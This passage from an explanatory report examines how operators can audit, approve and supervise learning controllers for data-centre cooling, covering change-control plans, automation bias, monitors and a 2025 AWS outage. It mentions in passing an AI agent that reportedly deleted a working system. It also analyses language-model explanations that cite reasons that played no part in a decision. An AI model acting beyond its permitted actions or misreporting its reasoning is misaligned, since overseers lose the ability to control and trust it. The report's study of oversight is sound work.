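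Daily retraining can hide a gradual decline in the plant's efficiency. As dirt builds up in a chiller, the model learns to predict higher energy use, so its predictions may stay accurate while the plant wastes more energy each month. Operators therefore also need a second model that is not retrained. If the plant uses 6% more energy than a model frozen in January predicts for the same weather and load, something has changed, even if the current model's error is only 1%.

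*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* describes a baseline that operators could use to judge the system's changes. The baseline is a physically constrained model trained on a year of data from the Frontier supercomputer. The paper compares the model's predictions with actual energy use and estimates that the cooling system wasted about 85 MWh over the year, concentrated in particular months, hours and operating conditions. An operator could use this pattern to decide where to look, but would still need an engineer to find the cause.

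### Attributions and simpler copies

Tests and meters can show that a change worked without showing why the controller made it. Feature attribution, a common form of explanation, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Luo and colleagues used a method of this kind to help choose BCOOLER's sensor readings, but it is less suited to explaining a single command. An attribution might link a prediction of low power use to cold weather, but the weather was equally cold for all 100,000 candidates, so it can't by itself explain why one of them was chosen. A more useful explanation compares the chosen setting with the runner-up, for example by reporting that it would use 12 kW less and stay 0.3°F further from the limit.

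Attributions can also be unstable. When two inputs rise and fall together, such as outdoor temperature and cooling load, a method may credit one input on one day and the other the next. Ullah and colleagues recommend testing for this by repeating the calculation with different comparison data, and found that data centre research has hardly done so.

Another approach is to train a simpler model to copy the controller. *LC-Opt* recorded a neural network's decisions and trained decision trees on them, giving more weight to situations where the choice of action mattered most. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the outdoor air is above a certain temperature. The first questions in the cooling tower's tree are about the humidity-adjusted outdoor temperature and the water temperature, as an engineer would expect. With 848 possible endpoints, the tree is too large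 to understand as a whole, but an engineer can trace any one decision through at most 17 questions.

A tree explains the network only if it copies the network accurately. For the cooling towers, the tree's settings differed from the network's by about 0.12°C on average. For the server cabinets, the average difference in coolant temperature was 4.36°C, so an engineer who read that tree could badly misunderstand what the network was doing.

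Judging by the figures in *LC-Opt*, the trees seem to perform worse than the network, although the paper concludes that they match it. For the cooling towers, the network's average reward was 397 and the tree's was 370. Conventional fixed rules scored 360 in a separate evaluation. The two evaluations are not exactly comparable, but the tree seems to have kept only about a quarter of the network's advantage over those rules. For the cabinets, the tree scored 1,695 and the fixed rules 1,697, so the tree kept none of the advantage. An operator could still run the cooling tower tree in place of the network. The tree's explanation would then be exact, because the tree would be the controller, but the improvement over fixed rules would be smaller.

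### When a language model explains the decision

*LC-Opt* also tests explanations in ordinary language. The team trained language models on the network's recorded decisions so that the models could both control the cooling and explain an action. In a presentation on *LC-Opt*, the team says this lets operators audit and validate what the controller does.

People with knowledge of cooling judged whether each explanation fitted the readings and the action, covered every part of the action and was factually correct. The main results consist of written comments on two examples, with no scores. In the second example, the controller was dividing coolant among three groups of servers. These are the readings in degrees Celsius and kilowatts:

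| Server group | Temperature | Heat load | Share of coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1°C | 21.6 kW | 19% |
| 2 | 33.6°C | 44.8 kW | 61% |
| 3 | 36.6°C | 33.7 kW | 20% |

The language model's explanation was that group 2 was relatively cool, which allowed the controller to shift cooling towards hotter or busier groups. But the controller had sent most of the coolant to group 2, more likely because of the heavy load there. The expert still called this explanation "one of the better examples" because it covered all three groups.

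The other explanation has similar problems. Its stated reason for giving group 3 the most coolant is to meet demand, although group 3 was the coolest and had the lightest load. It also describes the temperatures as tolerable, when two of the three were above 40°C, the top of the benchmark's ideal range. The expert noticed that the explanation gave no proper reason for how the coolant was divided, but agreed that the temperatures were moderate.

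Both explanations also mention wider benefits, such as decarbonisation. The controller for the server groups received only temperatures and heat loads, and its reward depended only on temperature, so decarbonisation cannot have influenced its decisions. The language model was trained on records of what the network did and had no access to the network's internal calculations, so it could give a reason that sounds right for a cooling system but played no part in the decision.

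These two examples show that a knowledgeable reader can approve a fluent explanation that contradicts the numbers beside it, but they are too few to establish how often such errors occur. Software can catch the simplest errors by checking every quoted value against the log and rejecting any reason based on an input the controller does not have.

A stronger test of an explanation is to change the factor it cites and run the controller again. If group 2 supposedly got more coolant because of its heavy load, an engineer can reduce that load in the recorded data and see whether the group's share of coolant falls. The altered readings have to be physically possible, since a controller may behave strangely in conditions that could never occur. An operator could repeat this for a few hundred decisions and report how often the command changed as the explanation implied. An explanation that passes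 has some connection with how the controller computed its command, which an expert's approval alone cannot establish.

### What an energy saving can hide

A controller can save energy by giving up something the energy meter does not measure. *LC-Opt* gives an example from a simulation in which a learning controller ran the server cabinets' cooling and fixed rules ran the cooling towers.

| Control of the server cabinets | Average cooling tower power | Time in the ideal temperature range |
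|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 237 kW | 77% |
| Learning controller without valve control | 218 kW | 65% |
| Learning controller with valve control | 217 kW | 77% |

Both learning controllers cut tower power by about 8%, but one kept the servers in the right temperature range for much less of the time. An operator who looked only at energy would consider them equally good.

Equipment wear is harder to measure. BCOOLER's two-hour limit on switching chillers would still allow 12 switches a day at a plant where there were two under the old rules. There is no evidence that BCOOLER wore out its chillers, but an alternate-day test would be unlikely to reveal such wear, because both controllers use the same machines and a bearing worn by one may fail while the other is running the plant. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the learning controller adjusted fan speeds throughout, while several fans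 under PID control ran at an almost constant speed for long periods. The adjustments may be what made the learning controller efficient, but they could also shorten the life of the fans. Operators can at least count starts and adjustments under each controller.

Water use often goes unmeasured as well. BCOOLER ran the cooling towers harder, which can evaporate more water, but its reward had no term for water. Ullah and colleagues found no mention of water use in the 28 control studies they classified, although they read only the abstracts.

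A controller may also save energy by using up a safety margin. BCOOLER, for example, sometimes ran the supply water as close as possible to the 45°F limit. This is legitimate if the people who set the limit expected the plant to run that close to it. If they chose 45°F because the old rules usually kept the water at 42°F, the plant has lost a margin that nobody decided to give up. If a pump fails and the water warms by 0.5°F a minute, staff have six minutes before it reaches the limit if it started at 42°F, but only 24 seconds if it started at 44.8°F. A count of past violations would not reveal this difference, because it would be zero in both cases.

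## How can an institution approve changes it has not yet seen?

A controller that runs the cooling water closer to its limit makes a significant change to the plant, which may not have been approved by anyone. Institutions normally rely on change control, a procedure for proposing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes. It assumes that one person proposes a specific change and another approves it. *Change Control for AI* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, explains that auditors check this by picking a state of the live system and asking who authorised it. Retraining can change a system's behaviour without changing its code, so there may be no authorisation to show them.

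ISACA, an association for IT auditors, calls such changes "silent logic shifts" and recommends that only approved retraining reach live systems. For a controller like BCOOLER, approving each new model separately would mean 365 approvals a year. An approver who receives 8.4 million new weights every morning has little to judge them by and would probably soon approve everything. The operator could instead retrain a few times a year. This is reasonable for a stable plant, but the controller would adapt more slowly to dirt, wear and new equipment.

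### Approving a class of changes

The main alternative to approving each change is to approve a class of changes in advance, as many IT departments already do. In ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, a "standard change" is a low-risk, well-understood and documented change that staff may make without seeking approval each time. Replacing a failed disk with an identical one is a typical example. The approver knows what the result will be because the same procedure has produced it many times.

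Retraining can follow the same procedure every night and still produce a different model each time. An approval based only on the procedure would therefore cover models that nobody had seen. Such an approval is worth little unless it requires each new model to pass tests.

The institution also has to decide which changes it permits, what its staff will monitor after release, how they will reverse a bad change, and which events end the permission. Without a list of such events, an approval written for a plant with three chillers would still apply after the operator installed a fourth.

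### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed version of this approach for medical devices. Its rules don't apply to data centres, but it faces a similar problem, because manufacturers want to keep retraining software that it has already assessed. A significant change normally requires a new submission. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defined in advance from its rules on "substantial modification", although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

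The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the 2025 reissue keeps. The last column of the table below applies these parts to cooling.

| Part | Content for a medical device | Possible equivalent for a cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen and whether software makes it automatically | Nightly retraining on data from the same sensors |
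| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | The tests for each new model and the steps for releasing it |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Energy saved, safety margin lost and extra wear |

Each permitted change must be linked to specific tests. If a new model fails a test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the model. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

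The FDA gives hypothetical examples that show how narrow the permission is. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms and finds that the new model can also predict a medical crisis. The manufacturer needs a new submission to offer this as a feature, because the plan contained no method for testing it. In another, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, which also requires a new submission. By the same logic, engineers at a cooling plant who found some of their test data missing could not substitute an easier test and still rely on the advance approval.

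*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, and the new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The team, which includes staff of the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, against 41.0% for the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of patients without it, against 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the new version met the requirement. The old version remains in use for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

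This was one update, published about two years after the FDA authorised the original device. A controller that retrains every night would go through about 700 models in that time. The FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, but warns that such updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic changes. The analogy therefore supports the structure of a plan more than it does nightly releases.

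It is also a poor fit for AI agents, because changes to their prompts, tools or underlying model are hard to list in advance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If a data centre operator rents a language model, the provider may also change the model without notice. Kovrr recommends running a fixed set of tests on a schedule, which can detect such a change but cannot prevent it.

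### An illustrative plan for a cooling controller

The illustrative plan below uses invented numbers for a plant like those in the BCOOLER trials. It measures models by the release score, which Luo and colleagues used to judge whether a model had learned what each setting does. A lower score is better. The reference model is an earlier version that staff have examined and frozen.

| Part of the plan | Content |
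|---|---|
| Permitted change | Nightly retraining on new data from the same sensors, with the same model structure, objective and limits |
| Tests before release | A release score of 0.8 or lower; an error of no more than 0.25°F in the predicted effect of a setpoint change on water temperature; an average setpoint within 2°F of the reference model's on 500 recorded situations |
| Release | Two hours in shadow mode; then, until midday, setpoints no more than 1°F from those that yesterday's model would choose |
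| Monitoring | Prediction errors, breaches of limits, time spent close to a limit, and energy use compared with the reference model's prediction |
| Reversal | Automatic return to the sequence of operations if a reading exceeds a limit by more than the tolerance |
| Changes that need human approval | New sensors, wider limits, a new objective, more exploration, or any change to this plan |
| End of permission | Three failed nights in a row, two automatic reversals in a month, a recalibrated safety sensor, a new chiller, or six months since the last review |

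The earlier release-score example shows how the first two tests work together. Model X fails with a score of 2.0. Model Z has the best score, 0.7, but its temperature error of 0.35°F is too large. Model Y scores 0.8 with an error of 0.20°F, so it passes both. If no model passes, yesterday's model stays in control and the software records the failure.

A human must approve wider limits because none of these tests can establish whether a limit is right. The release score measures what the model has learned about the plant, so it would not change if someone raised the maximum water temperature from 45 to 50°F. The score might not reflect a new objective either, because the model's predictions could remain accurate while the controller used them to pursue a different goal. When Luo and colleagues relaxed limits during the BCOOLER trials, the decisions depended on what the equipment could tolerate,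 which the model could not assess.

### Releasing a change in stages

Software companies often install a new version on a small share of their servers first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This staged release suits a job scheduler, which can run on one cluster while the others keep the old version. A cooling plant usually serves a whole building, so the operator can't try a new model on just 1% of it. The stages have to limit the model's authority instead, as the illustrative plan does in the morning.

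Two hours in shadow mode cover 24 control cycles but only eight separate 15-minute periods. That is enough to reveal a crash or a wildly wrong prediction, but not to reveal that a model wastes 2% more energy. A model released in April will also pass every stage without having controlled the plant in August.

Larger changes, such as a new model structure, deserve longer stages. An operator with several similar sites could try the change at one of them for a month. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a change will be the same on every device or adapted to each location. This distinction matters for data centres because, if each site's controller learns from its own data, a successful month at one site is only weak evidence of how the change will perform at another.

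### Limiting the rate of change and going back

A limit on the rate of change gives people and safeguards time to react. AWS responded to its October 2025 outage partly by planning to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. BCOOLER capped how far each continuous setting could move in one step, in addition to its two-hour limit on switching chillers.

A limit on single steps can still allow a large change. If a setpoint may move by 0.5°F every five minutes, it can cross the whole range from 40 to 52°F in two hours, so the operator also needs a limit on the total change per hour or per day. However, a tight limit can be dangerous when the plant has to respond quickly, so it should not delay emergency commands or a return to the old rules.

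Automatic reversal has to deal with both the plant and the model. Returning the plant to its sequence of operations protects the servers, but the faulty model will still be there when someone switches the controller back on. Reloading the previous day's model may not fix this. If a sensor has been giving false readings since Friday and the plant breaches a limit on Monday, Sunday's model has already learned from some of those readings. Engineers would have to reload a model trained before the fault began, and remove the false readings from the training data so that the next retraining doesn't bring the problem back.

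Automatic reversal works best for clear events such as a breached limit or missing data. Energy use varies so much from day to day that reversing after every afternoon of high use would often discard a good model. It is better to have an engineer investigate a sustained rise.

### Small changes that add up

Many small permitted changes can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study this problem under the name "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They define an acceptable update as one that is better on at least one measure and not much worse on any other. If *m<sub>k</sub>*(*f*) is the performance of model *f* on measure *k*, and ε<sub>k</sub> is the permitted loss, a new model *f*′ is acceptable if

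$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

The result depends on which model serves as *f*. In this invented example, the measures are the energy saving and the average margin between the water temperature and its limit. An update may reduce the saving by up to 0.5 percentage points and the margin by up to 0.3°F.

| Model | Energy saving | Temperature margin | Acceptable compared with the previous model? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
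|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0% | 3.00°F | | |
| Update 1 | 9.1% | 2.70°F | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 8.6% | 2.75°F | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 8.7% | 2.45°F | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 8.2% | 2.50°F | Yes | No |

Every update passes when compared with the one before it, yet the fourth is worse than the original on both measures. Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the decline at the second update. But an operator who made only that comparison could let a much-improved model decline almost to its original performance. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one.

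Measurement error makes the problem worse. A test that wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable models would approve about 18 in a year if every nightly model were unacceptable. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, performance regularly declined under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled errors across the series of tests reduced this risk and still approved most useful updates. However, these rules assume that conditions stay the same, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees fail when the data change over time. Conditions in a cooling plant change with the seasons and as equipment ages, so its operator can use the comparison with a fixed version but cannot rely on the statistical guarantee.

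Operators should compare the models' commands as well as their scores. If the average water setpoint rises by 0.1°F a week, no single model looks unusual, but the water is 5.2°F warmer after a year. Running the same 500 recorded situations through the new model and the reference model would reveal the shift.

The reference model will eventually become a poor guide, for instance after the operator replaces a chiller. Staff then have to choose a new reference model. If they promote the current model straight away, they accept all the changes since the last reference without examining them. They should first compare the current model with the old reference and decide whether the difference is acceptable.

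Different kinds of change can also be safe individually but unsafe together. Warmer water may be safe with two pumps running, and one pump may be enough when the water is cold, but warm water with only one pump could leave the plant with too little reserve. This is why the FDA's impact assessment covers the changes together as well as individually.

### Tests that go stale

A test can become outdated while every model continues to pass it. One of the BCOOLER team's tests assumed that two chillers would use less energy than one under a heavy load. If the operator installed a larger and more efficient chiller, this assumption might no longer hold, and the release score would penalise models that had learned the new relationship. Each test should list the equipment and sensors it depends on, so that replacing any of them prompts a review.

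Repeated use can also weaken a test. Engineers who keep adjusting a model's structure until it passes may end up with one that suits the test better than it suits the plant. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues made a fair comparison by testing both versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients, but those data would become less convincing if used to guide the design of many later versions.

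The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. A controller that learns one plant's behaviour cannot be tested this way, so its operator should hold back whole weeks of records for testing rather than random individual readings, which would be almost identical to the training examples recorded five minutes before and after them. Adding a few new weeks each season would keep the test current, and keeping a fixed core of older weeks would allow comparison over time.

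### Approval as a formality

An institution may also approve a plan so broad that it rules out almost nothing. Kovrr calls this the most common fault in such plans, although it gives no evidence for the ranking. For example, a plan that allows "any retraining that improves efficiency" leaves the supplier to decide what counts as an improvement. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

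The FDA also has powers that most data centre managers lack. It can refuse to authorise a plan, and departing from an authorised plan can lead to the seizure of a device. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that most changes to the plan need a new submission. In a data centre, the supplier might write the plan and the manager who wants the energy savings might approve it. An engineer responsible for keeping the servers running, who gains nothing from the savings, would be a better approver.

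The operator can check whether the tests still work by occasionally submitting a model that should fail, such as one that ignores the settings. Without this check, a year in which the release process accepted every model could mean either that the models were all good or that the tests are useless. The check takes almost no effort and poses almost no risk, provided that the software cannot send the bad model's commands to the plant.

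## Can people supervise a system that acts every few minutes?

Having engineers approve every action uses up the attention that automation is meant to save. Suppose an operator runs 20 cooling plants, each with a controller that makes 288 decisions a day, and an engineer needs 30 seconds to check each decision. Checking all 5,760 decisions would take 48 hours a day, so two engineers would have to work around the clock. If each decision included 12 settings, they would have 2.5 seconds per setting, enough to notice an extreme value but little else.

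Approval also causes delay. If all 20 plants decide at the same moment, the two engineers need the full five minutes to approve all the commands, and the last plants receive commands based on old readings. Google's server-floor controller acts every 30 seconds, so approving its commands would take all of one engineer's time. Google's operators had already complained about the effort of following a slower system's advice.

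*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for AI agents that plan and act over a long task. People instead have to supervise the agent as it works or review its overall performance. Some operators will have to provide supervision because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems.

### What automation leaves for people

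Watching a system may be harder than approving its actions. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, including the emergencies that the software can't handle. But people learn to handle emergencies by running the plant in ordinary conditions, and the software now does that.

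An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but after months of only watching may overcorrect and send the plant into oscillation. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator taking over from a failed controller doesn't have that time.

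Even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If a computer works faster and weighs more factors than people can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asks how people could do that if a computer replaced them because their judgement was inadequate.

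Good control can also hide a developing fault. If a chiller slowly loses capacity, a learning controller may compensate by running the pumps and cooling towers harder. The water stays at its target temperature until no reserve is left, and the engineer then has to take over when the plant is in its worst condition. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

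Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, but a software executive made a similar prediction about data centres, telling IT Brew that as AI takes over repeatable tasks, people will increasingly be left with the outlier events. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, an Uptime Institute analysis, Weinschenk (2026) found little direct research on skill loss in data centres and relied mainly on evidence from medicine and aviation. Data centre managers, though, described staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks.

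### Experiments on trust in automation

Psychologists use "complacency" for insufficient checking of a system that usually works, and "automation bias" for following a system's advice when other information contradicts it. The evidence for both comes mostly from simulated flying, simulated process control and medicine.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch any fault the software missed. For half of them, the software caught a constant share of faults, either 56% or 88%. For the others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. The group with changing reliability was soon catching over 80% of the missed faults, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Whether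 the constant share was 56% or 88% made no significant difference, so constant reliability seems to have reduced attention more than high reliability did. A cooling controller that performs steadily for months could have the same effect, although the simulation produced 16 faults every ten minutes, far more than a real plant would.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. Three groups of 14 had software that diagnosed faults, and a fourth worked without it. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the software, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had told them to check. In the group without it, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

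Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong, but they had spent no longer on each one than usual. The students who caught the error had slowed down. A log of which screens an engineer opened is therefore weak evidence of a real check. While the software was right, it raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with 91% for the students working by hand.

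Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and the AI was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

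Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did this but still found bias reported much weaker effects. Many of the remaining studies used online workers with no stake in the result. Engineers responsible for their own plant may therefore check more carefully than students do. Nobody seems to have measured this in a data centre, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks.

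### How much autonomy do operators accept?

TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey in which theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in networking decisions. Autonomous actions accounted for 28.5% of answers, up from about 20% in earlier rounds. Another 60% use AI for recommendations and trigger the automation by hand. When asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose an answer that combined trust with the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it, so the survey can't show which matters more.

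The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked data centre owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. The survey ran in April and May, and 613 people answered this question.

| Decision | Would allow it, 2025 | Would allow it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
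| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

The 31% figure measures willingness to let AI choose setpoints, not actual use, so it isn't directly comparable to theCUBE's similar 28.5%. The question also didn't specify the type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, considers cooling one of the most promising uses of AI despite the lack of support. Common objections include loss of control, poor visibility into decisions and harm to staff skills, which are reasonable given the experiments.

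Network teams seem more willing to delegate. According to TechTarget's *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026), 46% of 516 respondents to an IDC survey wanted tools that choose and carry out actions, while 41% wanted guidance only. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) reports that 80% of operators favour high or full autonomy and 24% endorse full autonomy without human oversight. Cisco sells network automation, so its figures deserve less weight.

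### Reviewing exceptions and samples

Operators can reduce the workload by having software send engineers only the unusual decisions. TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* recommends this for routine, reversible actions. A cooling decision might count as unusual if the controller's networks produce widely different outputs, if the setpoint is far from what it would be under the old rules, or if the predicted temperature is very close to a limit. If 1% of the fleet's decisions qualify, an engineer gets about 58 a day and, at five minutes each, can review them all in under five hours.

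This method finds only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to define. It can miss a bad setting on which all ten networks agree, or a slow drift in setpoints. Bainbridge's point about hidden faults suggests also checking how hard the plant is working. If a pump needs more speed each week to hold the same temperature, an engineer should be alerted even though the temperature is fine.

Random sampling can catch problems that nobody anticipated. If a share *p* of decisions is bad and an engineer reviews *n* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad decision is

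$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 60 of the day's 5,760 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one bad decision if 5% are bad, and a 45% chance if 1% are. If only one decision that day is bad, the chance is about 1%. Sampling is therefore good for detecting a widespread fault and almost useless for a rare, dangerous one. It also comes too late to prevent harm, but it lets reviewers work without time pressure, and Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers under those conditions.

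The formula assumes that the engineer recognises every bad decision in the sample. If the engineer misses half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. An operator can measure the miss rate by adding known bad decisions to the sample and counting how many the engineer finds. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a live controller fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but adding examples to the next day's review doesn't affect the plant.

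### Alarms and drills

Since people can't pay attention for long to a screen that rarely changes, Bainbridge gives that job to automatic alarms. An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. In the earlier example of a failed pump, an engineer with six minutes could start another pump, but if the plant leaves only 24 seconds, the response has to be automatic.

Too many alarms are almost as bad as none. If each of 20 plants raises ten alarms a day, operators get one about every seven minutes. They could let AI rank the alarms, as most of Uptime's respondents would, but they would then depend on another system that can fail without anyone noticing. Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" for rare events that people must notice quickly. A simple version sends a regular test signal and raises a warning if the signal doesn't arrive.

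In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice helps people notice faults that an alarm misses. They trained engineering students on a similar life-support simulation and analysed results from 23. They warned every student that the alarm could fail, but only some experienced failures during training. When the alarm later missed a fault, 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced a failure. This practice did not protect them against a different kind of failure. At the end, 74% of all participants accepted a false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

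Drills should therefore include silent alarms, wrong diagnoses and faulty sensors. Returning the plant to its sequence of operations for a day tests the old rules but gives staff little practice if those rules run automatically. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. If a controller saves 9% of cooling energy and staff run the plant without it for one eight-hour shift a month, annual use rises by only about 0.1%.

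Finding the staff may be harder, since 53% of operators in Uptime's survey had difficulty recruiting qualified people, up from 46% in 2025. Staff also cannot rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching them general problem-solving strategies. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts.

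### A second automated monitor

Software can check all 5,760 decisions without getting tired. For AI agents, the monitor is often another language model. An executive at Galileo, a Cisco company that makes AI monitoring software, told a conference that this approach doesn't scale to millions of transactions. TechTarget reports that several suppliers now offer smaller, cheaper monitoring models. These have yet to prove reliable at scale. Cost is a weaker objection for a cooling fleet, because it makes few decisions and fixed rules can check most of them.

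A monitor's value depends on how independent its mistakes are from the controller's. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 1% of those. Across the fleet, a dangerous decision then gets through about once every 17 days. If a tenth of the dangerous decisions result from a faulty sensor that the monitor also reads, and it misses all of these and 1% of the rest, one gets through about every 38 hours, roughly 11 times as often. Training both systems on the same records, or having the same engineers write the assumptions for both, can also create shared blind spots.

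Operators may underestimate the problem with sensors. On average, more than 90% of respondents to Uptime's operator survey were very or mostly confident in their operational data. In a separate Uptime Institute (2026) survey of 458 suppliers, service providers and engineering firms, three in four said at least some customers hesitate to deploy AI because they are concerned about data quality.

A better monitor uses different measurements. Because the servers' electricity ends up as heat, their power meters provide a check on the water sensors. If water flows at *m* kilograms a second and warms by Δ*T* degrees Celsius, the heat it carries away in kilowatts is

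$$Q = 4.19\,m\,\Delta T$$

A 1,000 kW load warms water flowing at 40 kg/s by about 6°C. If the supply sensor reads 1.1°C (2°F) too low, the water appears to warm by 7.1°C and the calculated heat is about 1,190 kW, 19% more than the servers are using. This mismatch gives an engineer a reason to check the instruments, even if the supply temperature looks fine.

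## What have recent outages shown about automated changes?

Three outages in late 2025 tested many of the records and safeguards described so far. The first two, at AWS and the internet services company Cloudflare, involved automation that follows fixed rules and does not learn. In the third, also at AWS, an AI agent reportedly deleted a working system. None began with cooling equipment, so they are only indirect evidence about learning controllers. But they show how long engineers can take to trace a change that software made, and what they need to stop it.

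### AWS, October 2025: a check that went out of date

The AWS outage began in the automation that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The DNS Planner produces traffic plans and the DNS Enactors apply them. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can continue if one fails. Each Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last one applied, and then applies it in turn to the service's endpoints, the named addresses customers use to reach it.

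AWS reports that on the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly because it had to keep retrying some endpoints. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then starts | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other endpoints | Applies plan 140 everywhere | 140 |
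| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | Starts to clean up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

The deletion removed every numerical address from the main endpoint's record, so computers trying to reach DynamoDB in Northern Virginia couldn't find it. Both Enactors had followed their rules. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by step 3. The fast one correctly classed plan 100 as old, but its clean-up apparently didn't check whether the plan was in use.

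A newer plan should soon have repaired the record, but deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying further plans. AWS does not explain exactly why. One possibility is that an Enactor needs a current plan to replace, and there no longer was one. Having three Enactors did not help because they all depended on the same damaged state, which engineers had to correct by hand.

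This kind of fault is hard to find by replaying decisions one at a time, because it arose from the order in which the two Enactors acted. The Planner's plans were all sound, and a replay of either Enactor alone would show it doing what its programmers intended. To reconstruct the fault, an investigator needs the plan number and time of every check, write and deletion, in a single sequence across all the Enactors. AWS has not published its logs, but it must have had such records to give so detailed an account.

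Either of two simple rules could have prevented the outage. The slow Enactor could have repeated its check at the moment of writing, or the system could have blocked any change that left a live service with an empty record. The second rule is an action constraint, so software could have guaranteed it.

### Finding the cause was the quick part

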